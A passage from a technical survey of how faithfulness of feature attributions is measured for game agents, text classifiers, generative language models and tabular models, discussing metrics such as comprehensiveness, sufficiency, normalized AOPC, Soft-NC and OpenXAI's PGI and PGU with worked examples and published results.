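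The researchers therefore also computed a partial version that keeps only the orders in which at least half the colours are already visible. It worked better, generally finding at least two of the three decisive pieces on at least 75% of the boards. But the partial scores lose one of the properties that make Shapley values attractive, because they no longer add up to the total change in the output.

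The agent was trained on boards with nearly everything hidden, yet its behaviour there was still not meaningful, so training on off-manifold inputs may not be enough to solve the problem they pose. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training the agent to estimate its chance of winning instead, because "about 50%" is a sensible answer when little is visible. A classifier could similarly have an "I don't know" option.

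The decisive pieces are also an imperfect standard because, as in the rule-based chess test, the network might recognise the move from something else. It probably used the line on most boards, since it found a winning move in 99% of cases, but this is only inferred from its success.

### What a win rewards

The great advantage of games is that they have a clear objective and a thousand of them can be scored easily, without human judges. The drawback is that the results help explain an agent built for the tournament. They may not apply to the stronger agent that saw every colour in training, let alone to a network that someone else has already trained.

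The test also covers only part of the input. The agent always sees which squares are occupied, and the researchers ignored scores on empty squares, although an empty square can decide a Connect Four game. Hiding colours works for Go and Hex too, but in chess and draughts the legal moves depend on which pieces belong to whom. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the approach to be difficult to extend to real tasks with many redundant features, and recommend it mainly for evaluating attribution methods.

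The score also rewards good advice, even when it is a poor explanation. If the agent would make a mistake when seeing the full board, a faithful attribution reveals the pieces behind that mistake, and the agent repeats it and loses. An unfaithful attribution might happen to reveal a threat the agent had overlooked, leading it to a better move and a win. A selector that consulted a perfect Connect Four program and ignored the agent's reasoning could probably beat every method in the table. The win rate would not detect such a selector, but randomisation tests would, because they check whether an attribution depends on what the network has learned.

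*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes a related distinction between explaining what an agent does, what happens as a result, and what someone predicts will happen. In its example, a self-driving car follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right, but turning left is an equally long route to the destination. The sign's direction explains why the car turns right but doesn't affect the length of the journey. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Hiding the sign's direction there lowers the expected reward from 9 to 4 for a car that uses only the direction.

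When a game position has several winning moves, some pieces may determine which one the agent picks even though hiding them doesn't change who wins. A faithful explanation of the move would mark those pieces as important, but a test based on who wins would count them as irrelevant.

The Breakthrough experiments cross these categories too, because the attributions explain the network's predictions while the removal test measures results. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), argues that Shapley values for an agent's predictions do not explain its performance. In Breakthrough, the pieces behind a high rating did matter for winning. That finding depends on both the network's ratings being accurate and the attributions being faithful, and the win rate cannot separate their effects.

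Researchers who evaluate language-model agents face a similar problem. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) concludes that the final win rate is too coarse to distinguish weak inference from poor strategy or a technical failure, and recommends recording the decisions made during the game. For Connect Four, researchers could also count how often the agent makes the same move with half the colours hidden as with the full board. This would measure how well an attribution preserves the agent's decision, regardless of whether the decision was good.

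Beechey and colleagues isolate single decisions differently. They hide features only in the situation they want to explain and let the agent see everything afterwards, so any change in the result comes from that one decision. They also avoid special training by averaging the agent's behaviour over situations it actually reaches that match the visible features. This is conditional substitution, so it can credit a feature the agent ignores, as with the property-tax column.

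Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. With 20 features, there are more than a million subsets to consider for every situation, and each requires its own estimate of how the game would continue. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a single model to estimate the results for every situation and subset. This makes larger problems feasible, but the model's errors can affect the explanation.

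## What changes when the input is text?

A sentence, like a chess position, is made of separate units, and removing one can leave another valid input with a different meaning. A pixel can fade gradually to grey, but no word lies halfway between "good" and "bad". Language models turn tokens into lists of numbers, which can be shrunk towards zero, but the points along the way don't correspond to any word.

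Order and grammar affect meaning too, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things despite containing the same words. Words that affect each other's meaning can also be far apart. In "I wouldn't say that anyone in the cast was good", the negation applies to "good", eight words later, so a patch of neighbouring words could easily include one without the other.

Texts also vary in length, so deleting one word removes a fifth of a five-word review but almost nothing of a long one. The features also depend on the model, because one model may treat "unwatchable" as a single token while another splits it into "un", "watch" and "able". The two attributions then have different lengths, and a deletion test on the second model can remove "un" and leave "watchable".

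### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used faithfulness scores for text come from a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), *ERASER*. It combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. These passages are called rationales. An attribution can produce a rationale too, made up of its highest-scoring tokens. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ for the attribution's rationale. Then

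$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the model needed the removed words, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone preserves the output.

To avoid depending on one rationale length, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, an idea they took from Samek and colleagues' test for images. With $B$ as the set of these cut-offs and $r_k$ as the tokens up to cut-off $k$:

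$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right)$$

If the cut-offs advance one token at a time, this is exactly the MoRF score from the deletion test. Sufficiency likewise becomes the LeRF score, because keeping only the top tokens means removing the less relevant ones. The percentages make documents of different lengths more comparable, but only roughly, since one per cent is about 48 tokens in the average medical article in the benchmark and a sixth of a token in the average sentence pair.

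### Deleting "not"

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these probabilities for "negative":

| Text | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| This film is not good | 0.95 | – |
| This film is good | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| This film is not | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| This film is | 0.50 | 0.45 |

"Not" is the top word by a wide margin, and deleting it leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Lost evidence can't explain the whole drop of 0.92, because deleting both words removes more evidence and lowers the output by only 0.45. The rest of the drop comes from the new sentence, which is evidence for "positive".

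"Good" is harder to score because the direction of its effect depends on whether "not" is present, which no single number can express. Deleting "good" from the full sentence lowers the output by 0.35, so it seems to support "negative". But adding it to "This film is" lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.03, so there it counts against "negative". Its Shapley value averages the two effects, (0.35 − 0.47)/2 = −0.06, while the value for "not" is (0.92 + 0.10)/2 = 0.51.

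A mask token, which marks a position as hidden, doesn't solve the problem, because "This film is ___ good" still reads like praise and a language model filling the gap might well choose "very". Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as a possible reference for a sentence, but a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so comparing the two can only show which wording the model responds to.

The same problem occurs in real reviews. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) includes a film review whose negative sentiment depends on the phrase "very little positive", which becomes "very positive" when "little" is removed.

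### Text unlike the training data

Deleting words from a sentence usually leaves a fragment. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If a mask token replaces the word, every importance score compares the real output with the output for a lone mask token. The sentiment data never contained that token, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and other training choices. Readers of the explanation, however, expect it to reflect what the model learned from the data.

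Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens: deleting them, replacing them with mask tokens, setting their numerical representations to zero, making the network ignore their positions, and averaging over replacements generated by a language model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two standard text models, on each of two datasets. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and ignored positions. It was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zeros than with mask tokens, and often more than ten points lower with language-model replacements than with the best method.

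They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the input is further from the training data. This is doubtful for the language-model replacements, which can be ordinary text with a different meaning.

Their remedy is to add a damaged copy of every training text, with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods.

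It also changed the faithfulness scores. One explanation method, random search, tries random sets of tokens and keeps the set that scores best on the metric. The scores below are in percentage points. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in BoolQ is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Score and method | Ordinary training | Training with damaged copies |
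|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency on SNLI, LIME (lower is better) | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Sufficiency on SNLI, random search | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| Comprehensiveness on BoolQ, LIME (higher is better) | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Comprehensiveness on BoolQ, random search | 55.78 | 31.62 |

The negative score means ordinary models were more confident on a few selected tokens than on the full text. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find tokens that push a model's confidence to an extreme. The optimiser that produced the false bird's head exploited the same weakness.

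As with the credit model, the results apply to the retrained model rather than the original. Retraining can also make the model rely less on a clear word like "good", because random removal can turn "not good" into "good" while the label stays "negative".

### Choosing the winner

The choice of removal method can also decide which attribution method wins, as it did for linear models. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared three methods on film-review sentences. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change. Marg averages over the words that a language model would put in its place. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding, a filler token. Higher is better in every column:

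| Method | Important words deleted | Important words replaced by a language model | Unimportant words replaced by padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that these tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods, and that researchers shouldn't use them to compare methods. That goes a little too far. HEDGE came last whether the important words were deleted or replaced, and a result that holds under several kinds of removal is still informative.

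They found a similar problem with robustness metrics, which give higher scores when similar sentences get similar attributions. They built a classifier that first selects about 20% of the words and then sees only those, so we know which words it used. They then searched for synonym substitutions that changed its selection but not its prediction. With 10% of the words changed, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the classifier selected entirely different words. A faithful attribution would also change completely, and a robustness metric would penalise it. This classifier was unusually selective, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary models.

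### How high can the score go?

A perfect attribution can score well on one model and badly on another, as the four-feature example in the first section showed. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied how much this matters for text. AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", is the average drop from the deletion test, here without counting the starting point. With four features that are all present, the order of removal can produce these scores:

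| How the model combines the features | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 for either of two features, 0.3 for either of the others | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for both of two features together, 0.3 for both of the others | 0.65 | 0.925 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.60 is the best possible score for the third model but below the lowest possible score for the fourth. Both models' patterns occur in text. A review that calls a film "dull" and "boring" gives the same evidence twice, and the meaning of "not good" depends on both words.

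Normalized AOPC rescales each score by the limits for that model and that text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

For comprehensiveness, 1 is the best possible score and 0 the worst. For sufficiency it is the other way round.

Edin and colleagues first tried every possible order of removing the words from 339 very short Yelp reviews. The highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. A 12-word review has 479 million possible orders, so for longer texts they used a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders.

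Normalization mostly affected comparisons between models. On five sets of longer texts, the rank correlation between the raw and normalized orderings of models fell as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency. For orderings of attribution methods applied to the same model, the correlation stayed between 0.81 and 0.99. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared models using raw scores, and those comparisons may be wrong.

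The calculation takes about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, and far longer on a news dataset where the search had to keep 1,000 partial orders instead of five. Normalization also keeps the original way of removing words. A score of 1 means that no other order is better at lowering the output, even if that order works by creating strange or reversed sentences.

### Words that people marked

Human rationales are the textual counterpart of object masks. ERASER uses intersection over union, a metric from computer vision, and counts a match when the attribution's passage and a marked passage overlap by more than half. For attributions that score every token, it measures how highly the marked tokens rank, where 1 is a perfect score.

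These comparisons measure plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness. ERASER tested attention, the weights that a network uses when it combines information from different tokens, alongside LIME and random scores:

| Dataset and method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
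| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Commonsense questions, attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Commonsense questions, LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Commonsense questions, random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

On the commonsense questions, LIME's scores agreed with people less than random scores did, but LIME was clearly the best on both faithfulness measures. On two other datasets, it was the best on all three measures, so plausibility and faithfulness don't always conflict.

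Models can also reach their answers in ways that people wouldn't. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document. When they blanked out the questions, the model gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful attribution for many of those answers should give the question little weight, even though a person would need the question to answer it.

A faithful attribution can also disagree with human annotations when the model makes an error. In an example from *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a sentiment model misclassified the review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", presumably as praise. If the model relied on "masterpiece" and gave little weight to "not", a faithful attribution should reflect that, and it would not match the annotations of someone who marked "not" as the key word.

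The instructions to annotators also affect scores. For sentence pairs where the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, annotators could mark words only in the second, so an attribution that correctly credits the first sentence loses points. In three of the seven datasets, the original markings may not have covered all the evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues added complete markings for only some of the texts.

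Human rationales can still show whether an explanation will look sensible to its readers. Like object masks, they can also reveal a model's mistakes when the attribution is known to be reliable. But researchers continue to use them as a general measure of quality. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, count agreement with people as one of four measures of effectiveness and include LIME's agreement score of 0.9685 among their main results. Dhaini and colleagues measured the properties separately and found that DeepLIFT scored best for faithfulness, SHAP for plausibility and Integrated Gradients for low complexity.

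### When the output is also text

A language model that writes an answer has no single class score to explain. It produces a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats the process. A common solution is to add up the log-probabilities of the tokens it wrote, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) does. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

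In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) adapt comprehensiveness by removing the $k$ highest-scoring words or sentences from the input and measuring how much the log-probability of the original response falls. They also remove random sets of words or sentences and check whether the total attribution score of those that remain predicts the response's probability. Unlike the first test, the second depends on the sizes of the scores and not only on their order.

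The AT2 method learns how much weight to give each part of a model's attention by observing the effects of random removals. It did about as well on both tests as methods that need dozens of removals for every new response. But AT2 learns to predict the same effects that the tests measure, so this result is better evidence of its efficiency than of its faithfulness in any wider sense. In a separate experiment, a model answered questions better when it was given only the passages AT2 ranked highly.

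Adding up log-probabilities can also give wording as much weight as content. In one of their examples, the model is asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal and answers "21 yards". Suppose that removing the relevant sentence lowers the probability of "21" from 0.9 to 0.1, a log-probability drop of 2.2. Removing another sentence might only make the model prefer a different phrasing, lowering the probabilities of five ordinary words in the original answer from 0.9 to 0.6 each. Those drops add up to 2.0, almost as much, although the answer is still 21.

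Scoring whole sentences also requires choosing how to combine token scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them within each sentence. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. A two-token sentence that scores 0.2 on each token averages 0.2 and ranks higher, but adding the scores would reverse the order.

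### The model's own words

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". If an attribution credits the French words, it correctly explains the next-token prediction but gives little information about which English word mattered.

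On 120 factual questions, Integrated Gradients gave 29% of the attribution to the model's own earlier tokens and 25% to the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the question hardly mattered. When he allowed only the prompt to receive scores, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. Explaining a token's log-probability instead of its probability changed the ranking even more (a correlation of 0.47), although both numbers describe the same prediction.

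Nguyen therefore recommends that a deletion test change only the features that can receive scores, hold everything else fixed, and measure the same output that the attribution explains. When the test met these conditions, Integrated Gradients rankings beat random ones for 91% of tokens on deletion and 78% on insertion. The experiment used one attribution method and answers of at most 16 tokens.

Applying Nguyen's rule to a complete response means scoring the original text again rather than letting the model write a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses fixed responses, from six models but only seven prompts. This makes the scores comparable, but the original response can reveal the answer. If it mentions Paris twice, the model can still easily predict the second mention from the first after the source is removed.

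*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the input, has the model write a new text, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text supports the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every attribution method, because the model could often write something plausible from memory. A small effect may therefore mean that the attribution method selected the wrong sentence or that the model could produce the fact without the removed sentence. The paper's scores also run in the opposite direction from ERASER's, so lower comprehensiveness is better.

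### Comparing every possible next token

Another approach compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the input changes. The scores Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which adapt comprehensiveness and sufficiency, use the Hellinger distance $H$ between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Write $P$ for the original probabilities, $P_0$ for those after erasing the whole input, and $P_{\text{kept}}$ and $P_{\text{removed}}$ for those after keeping or removing the important tokens:

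$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_{\text{kept}})\right)}{H(P, P_0)} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{\text{removed}})}{H(P, P_0)}$$

Higher scores are better for both metrics. They use each token's attribution score, which is between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping the token (or of removing it, for Soft-NC), rather than setting a cut-off for importance.

Huang and Chan found that Soft-NS rewards high scores in themselves. If four words score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the test keeps two of them on average, but if every score is halved, it keeps only one. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with Integrated Gradients. The random scores then beat all six established methods on Soft-NS. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen value $\pi$, so the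 test keeps the same expected number of words for every method.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) ranks its own method first on Soft-NC and Soft-NS. The method also ranked first on older deletion metrics, so the number of words kept probably doesn't fully explain its advantage.

After the correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for both of the language models that Huang and Chan tested. On Soft-NC, they still beat three of eight methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average Soft-NC on both models, but on one model this depended on a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while every score on the other four datasets was below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average falls from 0.92 to 0.55, slightly below two older methods at 0.57.

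A Soft-NC score above 1 means that removing some words changed the output more than erasing all of them, as also happened when "not" was removed from the film review. This scores as especially strong evidence of faithfulness, but the damaged text may simply have led the model to a different answer.

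## What changes when the input is a table or a time series?

The columns of a table can have different units, ranges and meanings. A loan application, for example, might record the applicant's age, income, type of housing and missed payments. Metrics for photographs treat all features as the same kind of thing, which is reasonable for pixels but not for columns.

### Columns are not pixels

Adding 10 to every column of a loan application could make the applicant ten years older and ten euros richer. Evaluators usually avoid this mismatch by rescaling each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling works well for income but poorly for rare yes-or-no facts. If 2% of applicants have been bankrupt, the standard deviation of that column is 0.14, so changing "no" to "yes" moves the value by about seven standard deviations, which noise of one standard deviation will almost never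 do.

Categories cause more trouble. Most models need numbers, so the analyst either gives each category a code (1 for renting, 2 for owning) or uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Suppose a 19-year-old applicant rents a flat, has been in the same job for a year and is employed, with zeros for "self-employed" and "unemployed". A deletion test might alter the record like this:

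| Column | Original value | New value | What the record now describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 1 | 11 (column mean) | A 19-year-old who started the job at age 8 |
| Employed | 1 | 0.7 (column mean) | Someone 70% employed, with no other status |
| Housing code | 1 (rents) | 1.6 (Gaussian noise) | A type of housing between renting and owning |

None of these people can exist, but the first record is the hardest to catch because 11 is an ordinary value for that column and is impossible only given the applicant's age.

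The effect on the score depends on the model. A decision tree typically splits a one-hot column at 0.5, so replacing an employed applicant's 1 with 0.7 doesn't change the output, even if employment decided the result. For an unemployed applicant, the same replacement raises the value from 0 to 0.7 and reverses the decision. A faithful attribution would therefore score badly for employed applicants and well for unemployed ones.

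Using zero as the baseline value has a different flaw. Changing "employed" from 1 to 0 leaves the applicant with no employment status. Setting "unemployed" to 0 changes nothing, because it is already 0, so this baseline can't test whether the model relied on the applicant not being unemployed, as it may well have. Empty chess squares had the same problem. Replacing all of a category's columns together with values from a real applicant guarantees a valid category, though it may still clash with the rest of the record.

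One-hot encoding also changes complexity scores. It expands German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, from 20 columns to 60. The extra columns raise the highest possible entropy of an attribution from 3.00 to 4.09, although the encoding adds no information.

Tables also have few features. COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, has seven columns in a common version. Removing one column deletes a seventh of the input, far more than removing one patch deletes from a photograph. Removing the "top ten" features from a ten-column table leaves the same blank record for every attribution. Percentages don't help much, since 5% of ten columns is half a column. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) uses percentages for wide databases and absolute counts for narrow ones. It also notes that similar scores can come from different columns, which is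 expected when columns contain overlapping information.

Finally, columns have no natural neighbours, as the shuffle argument showed, so a table has no equivalent of a patch or a blur.

### Tests that depend on their settings

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, reviewed 65 studies that evaluated explanations of tables or time series without human judges. They found 20 criteria and sorted them into six groups, including fidelity to the model, complexity and safety. The evidence behind the criteria is limited, since at least seven of them were each tested in only one of the 65 studies.

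Several researchers had adapted fidelity tests from images and text to tables. The review reports that the results often changed with the tests' settings, including the size and type of the alterations made to the input. A high score may therefore reflect the settings rather than the quality of the explanation.

The main alternative is to apply the explanation method to a transparent model and compare the attribution with the model's workings, which can be inspected directly. Velmurugan and colleagues consider this impractical for real applications, because nobody needs an explanation method for a model they can already read. They also warn that evaluators rarely consider what each method is meant to measure. LIME estimates how strongly the output responds to a feature for inputs close to the given case, while SHAP estimates how far the feature moved the output from its average. This difference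 strongly affects the best-known benchmark for tables.

### OpenXAI and the coefficients

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, assembled seven real datasets with between 7 and 23 columns, plus a synthetic one with 20. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each. A logistic regression multiplies each column by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

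Here $p$ is the predicted probability and the left-hand side is the log-odds. OpenXAI treats the coefficients as the true attribution for every row. Its six agreement scores compare the attribution under test with these coefficients. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top $K$ features that the two have in common.

Coefficients are a reasonable answer to the question "how strongly does the model respond to this column?" They do not tell an applicant which facts made the difference. Suppose a model has three rescaled columns, each with a mean of 0:

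| | Income | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ana's values | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Ana's contributions | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Ben's values | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben's contributions | 1.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

A column's contribution is its coefficient times the value's distance from the mean, which is also its SHAP value for the log-odds when missing columns are filled from the overall data. Ana's income is almost average, so it barely affected her result. SHAP ranks her savings first, her years in the job second and her income last. The coefficients rank income first, savings second and years in the job last for both Ana and Ben. Judged against the coefficients, all three positions in Ana's SHAP ranking are wrong.

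Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to judging every row against the same list, since these explanations are meant to describe individual cases. Other researchers have used the contributions themselves as the truth. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes this approach and warns that the results depend heavily on how one measures similarity to the truth.

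### The prediction-gap scores

A neural network has no such coefficients, so Agarwal and colleagues also included two scores that need no known truth. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, adds a little Gaussian noise to the top $k$ features and measures the average change in the predicted probability. PGU adds noise to all the others instead:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x'_{\text{top } k})|\,\right] \qquad \text{PGU} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x'_{\text{rest}})|\,\right]$$

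A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. Both scores combine the results for all values of $k$. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that they count changes in the output in either direction, whereas comprehensiveness rewards only a fall. Noise that raises an applicant's chance of a loan therefore counts as much towards PGI as noise that lowers it.

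These are the results for logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, and on Adult Income, which is about predicting whether someone has a high income:

| Method | HELOC, feature agreement | HELOC, PGI | HELOC, PGU | Adult, feature agreement | Adult, PGI | Adult, PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.999 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
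| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.924 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 | 0.096 | 0.359 | 0.062 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.363 | 0.062 | 0.125 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.188 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

SHAP looks barely better than random on HELOC, but plain gradients were certain to score highest because the gradient of a logistic regression is its coefficients multiplied by a single number, which leaves the feature ranking unchanged. Integrated Gradients normally multiplies the gradients by the distance from a baseline, which would have put its score near SHAP's. Its perfect score suggests that the benchmark used a version without that step.

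PGI seems to confirm the ranking independently, but it has the same preference built in. If the noise on every column has standard deviation $\sigma$, then noise on a set of columns $S$ changes the log-odds by an amount with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j \in S}\beta_j^2}.$$

This formula doesn't include the applicant's own values, so adding noise favours the coefficients' ranking for both Ana and Ben. Setting Ana's columns to their means would instead favour SHAP's ranking, much as Picard and colleagues' proof about baselines and linear models would suggest.

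### Does a linear test tell us about a nonlinear model?

A linear model lacks most of the features that make explanation difficult. Its log-odds have the same slope everywhere, and one column's effect never depends on another. Suppose a different model approves anyone who earns over €2,000 a month. For an applicant who earns €5,000, the gradient for income is zero, although income decided the result. A method with a perfect score on OpenXAI's linear test would miss the role of income here.

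The linear test is still useful for finding mistakes. Once the evaluator has decided whether to ask about slopes or contributions, a method that fails the test has a fault in its design, settings or code. Passing is only weak evidence that the method works on neural networks. *The Blame Problem* adds that researchers must define the true scores separately for each class of model, so a linear model's coefficients can't serve as the standard for other classes.

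Agarwal and colleagues' synthetic data partly fills this gap. They generated well-separated clusters of rows, with a different set of relevant columns in each, and made the columns independent within each cluster. They prove that the most accurate model on such data will use the intended columns. Columns in real tables are often correlated, in which case an equally accurate model may use other columns. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore judges explanations by the features that influenced the model rather than those that produced the correct answer in the data.

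On real data, PGI and PGU are the only faithfulness scores that OpenXAI offers for neural networks. Rawal and colleagues show how they can fail with a model that outputs 1 if the first of two features is above zero and 0 otherwise. For a case where both features equal 2, the first feature is clearly the important one. But PGI detects this only if the noise is large enough to push the feature below zero:

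| Standard deviation of the noise | PGI, first feature ranked top | PGI, second feature ranked top |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 |

When the noise is small, the right answer can barely be distinguished from the wrong one, and large noise is more likely to create off-manifold inputs. They argue that choosing a suitable noise width requires knowing what the explanation should be.

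Their alternative, AXE, creates no artificial rows. It takes the columns that the explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those columns alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the original case. They tested it on ten models doctored to hide their reliance on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, from LIME or SHAP. For all ten, AXE scored explanations that highlighted the protected attribute above those that highlighted the decoy column. PGI failed to do so for three of the models and PGU for seven.

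These results favour AXE for detecting this kind of deception. But AXE measures how well a column predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. In the earlier credit example, an explanation that named the property-tax column, which the model doesn't use, would get a perfect AXE score.

### Thirty-two tables and an image metric

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison. They used 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features from TabArena, a curated collection of tables. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and XGBoost. They explained up to five cases per class with LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean.

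They left out localisation metrics because tables have no spatial structure. They included Selectivity, a deletion test that Quantus supports only for images, and got it to run by reshaping each row into the four-dimensional format of an image and treating each column as a pixel. Reshaping is harmless if the columns are still removed one at a time, but they still had to choose what values should replace the removed ones.

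The table shows the range of average scores over ten bands of model accuracy, for cases that all three models classified correctly:

| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
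| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

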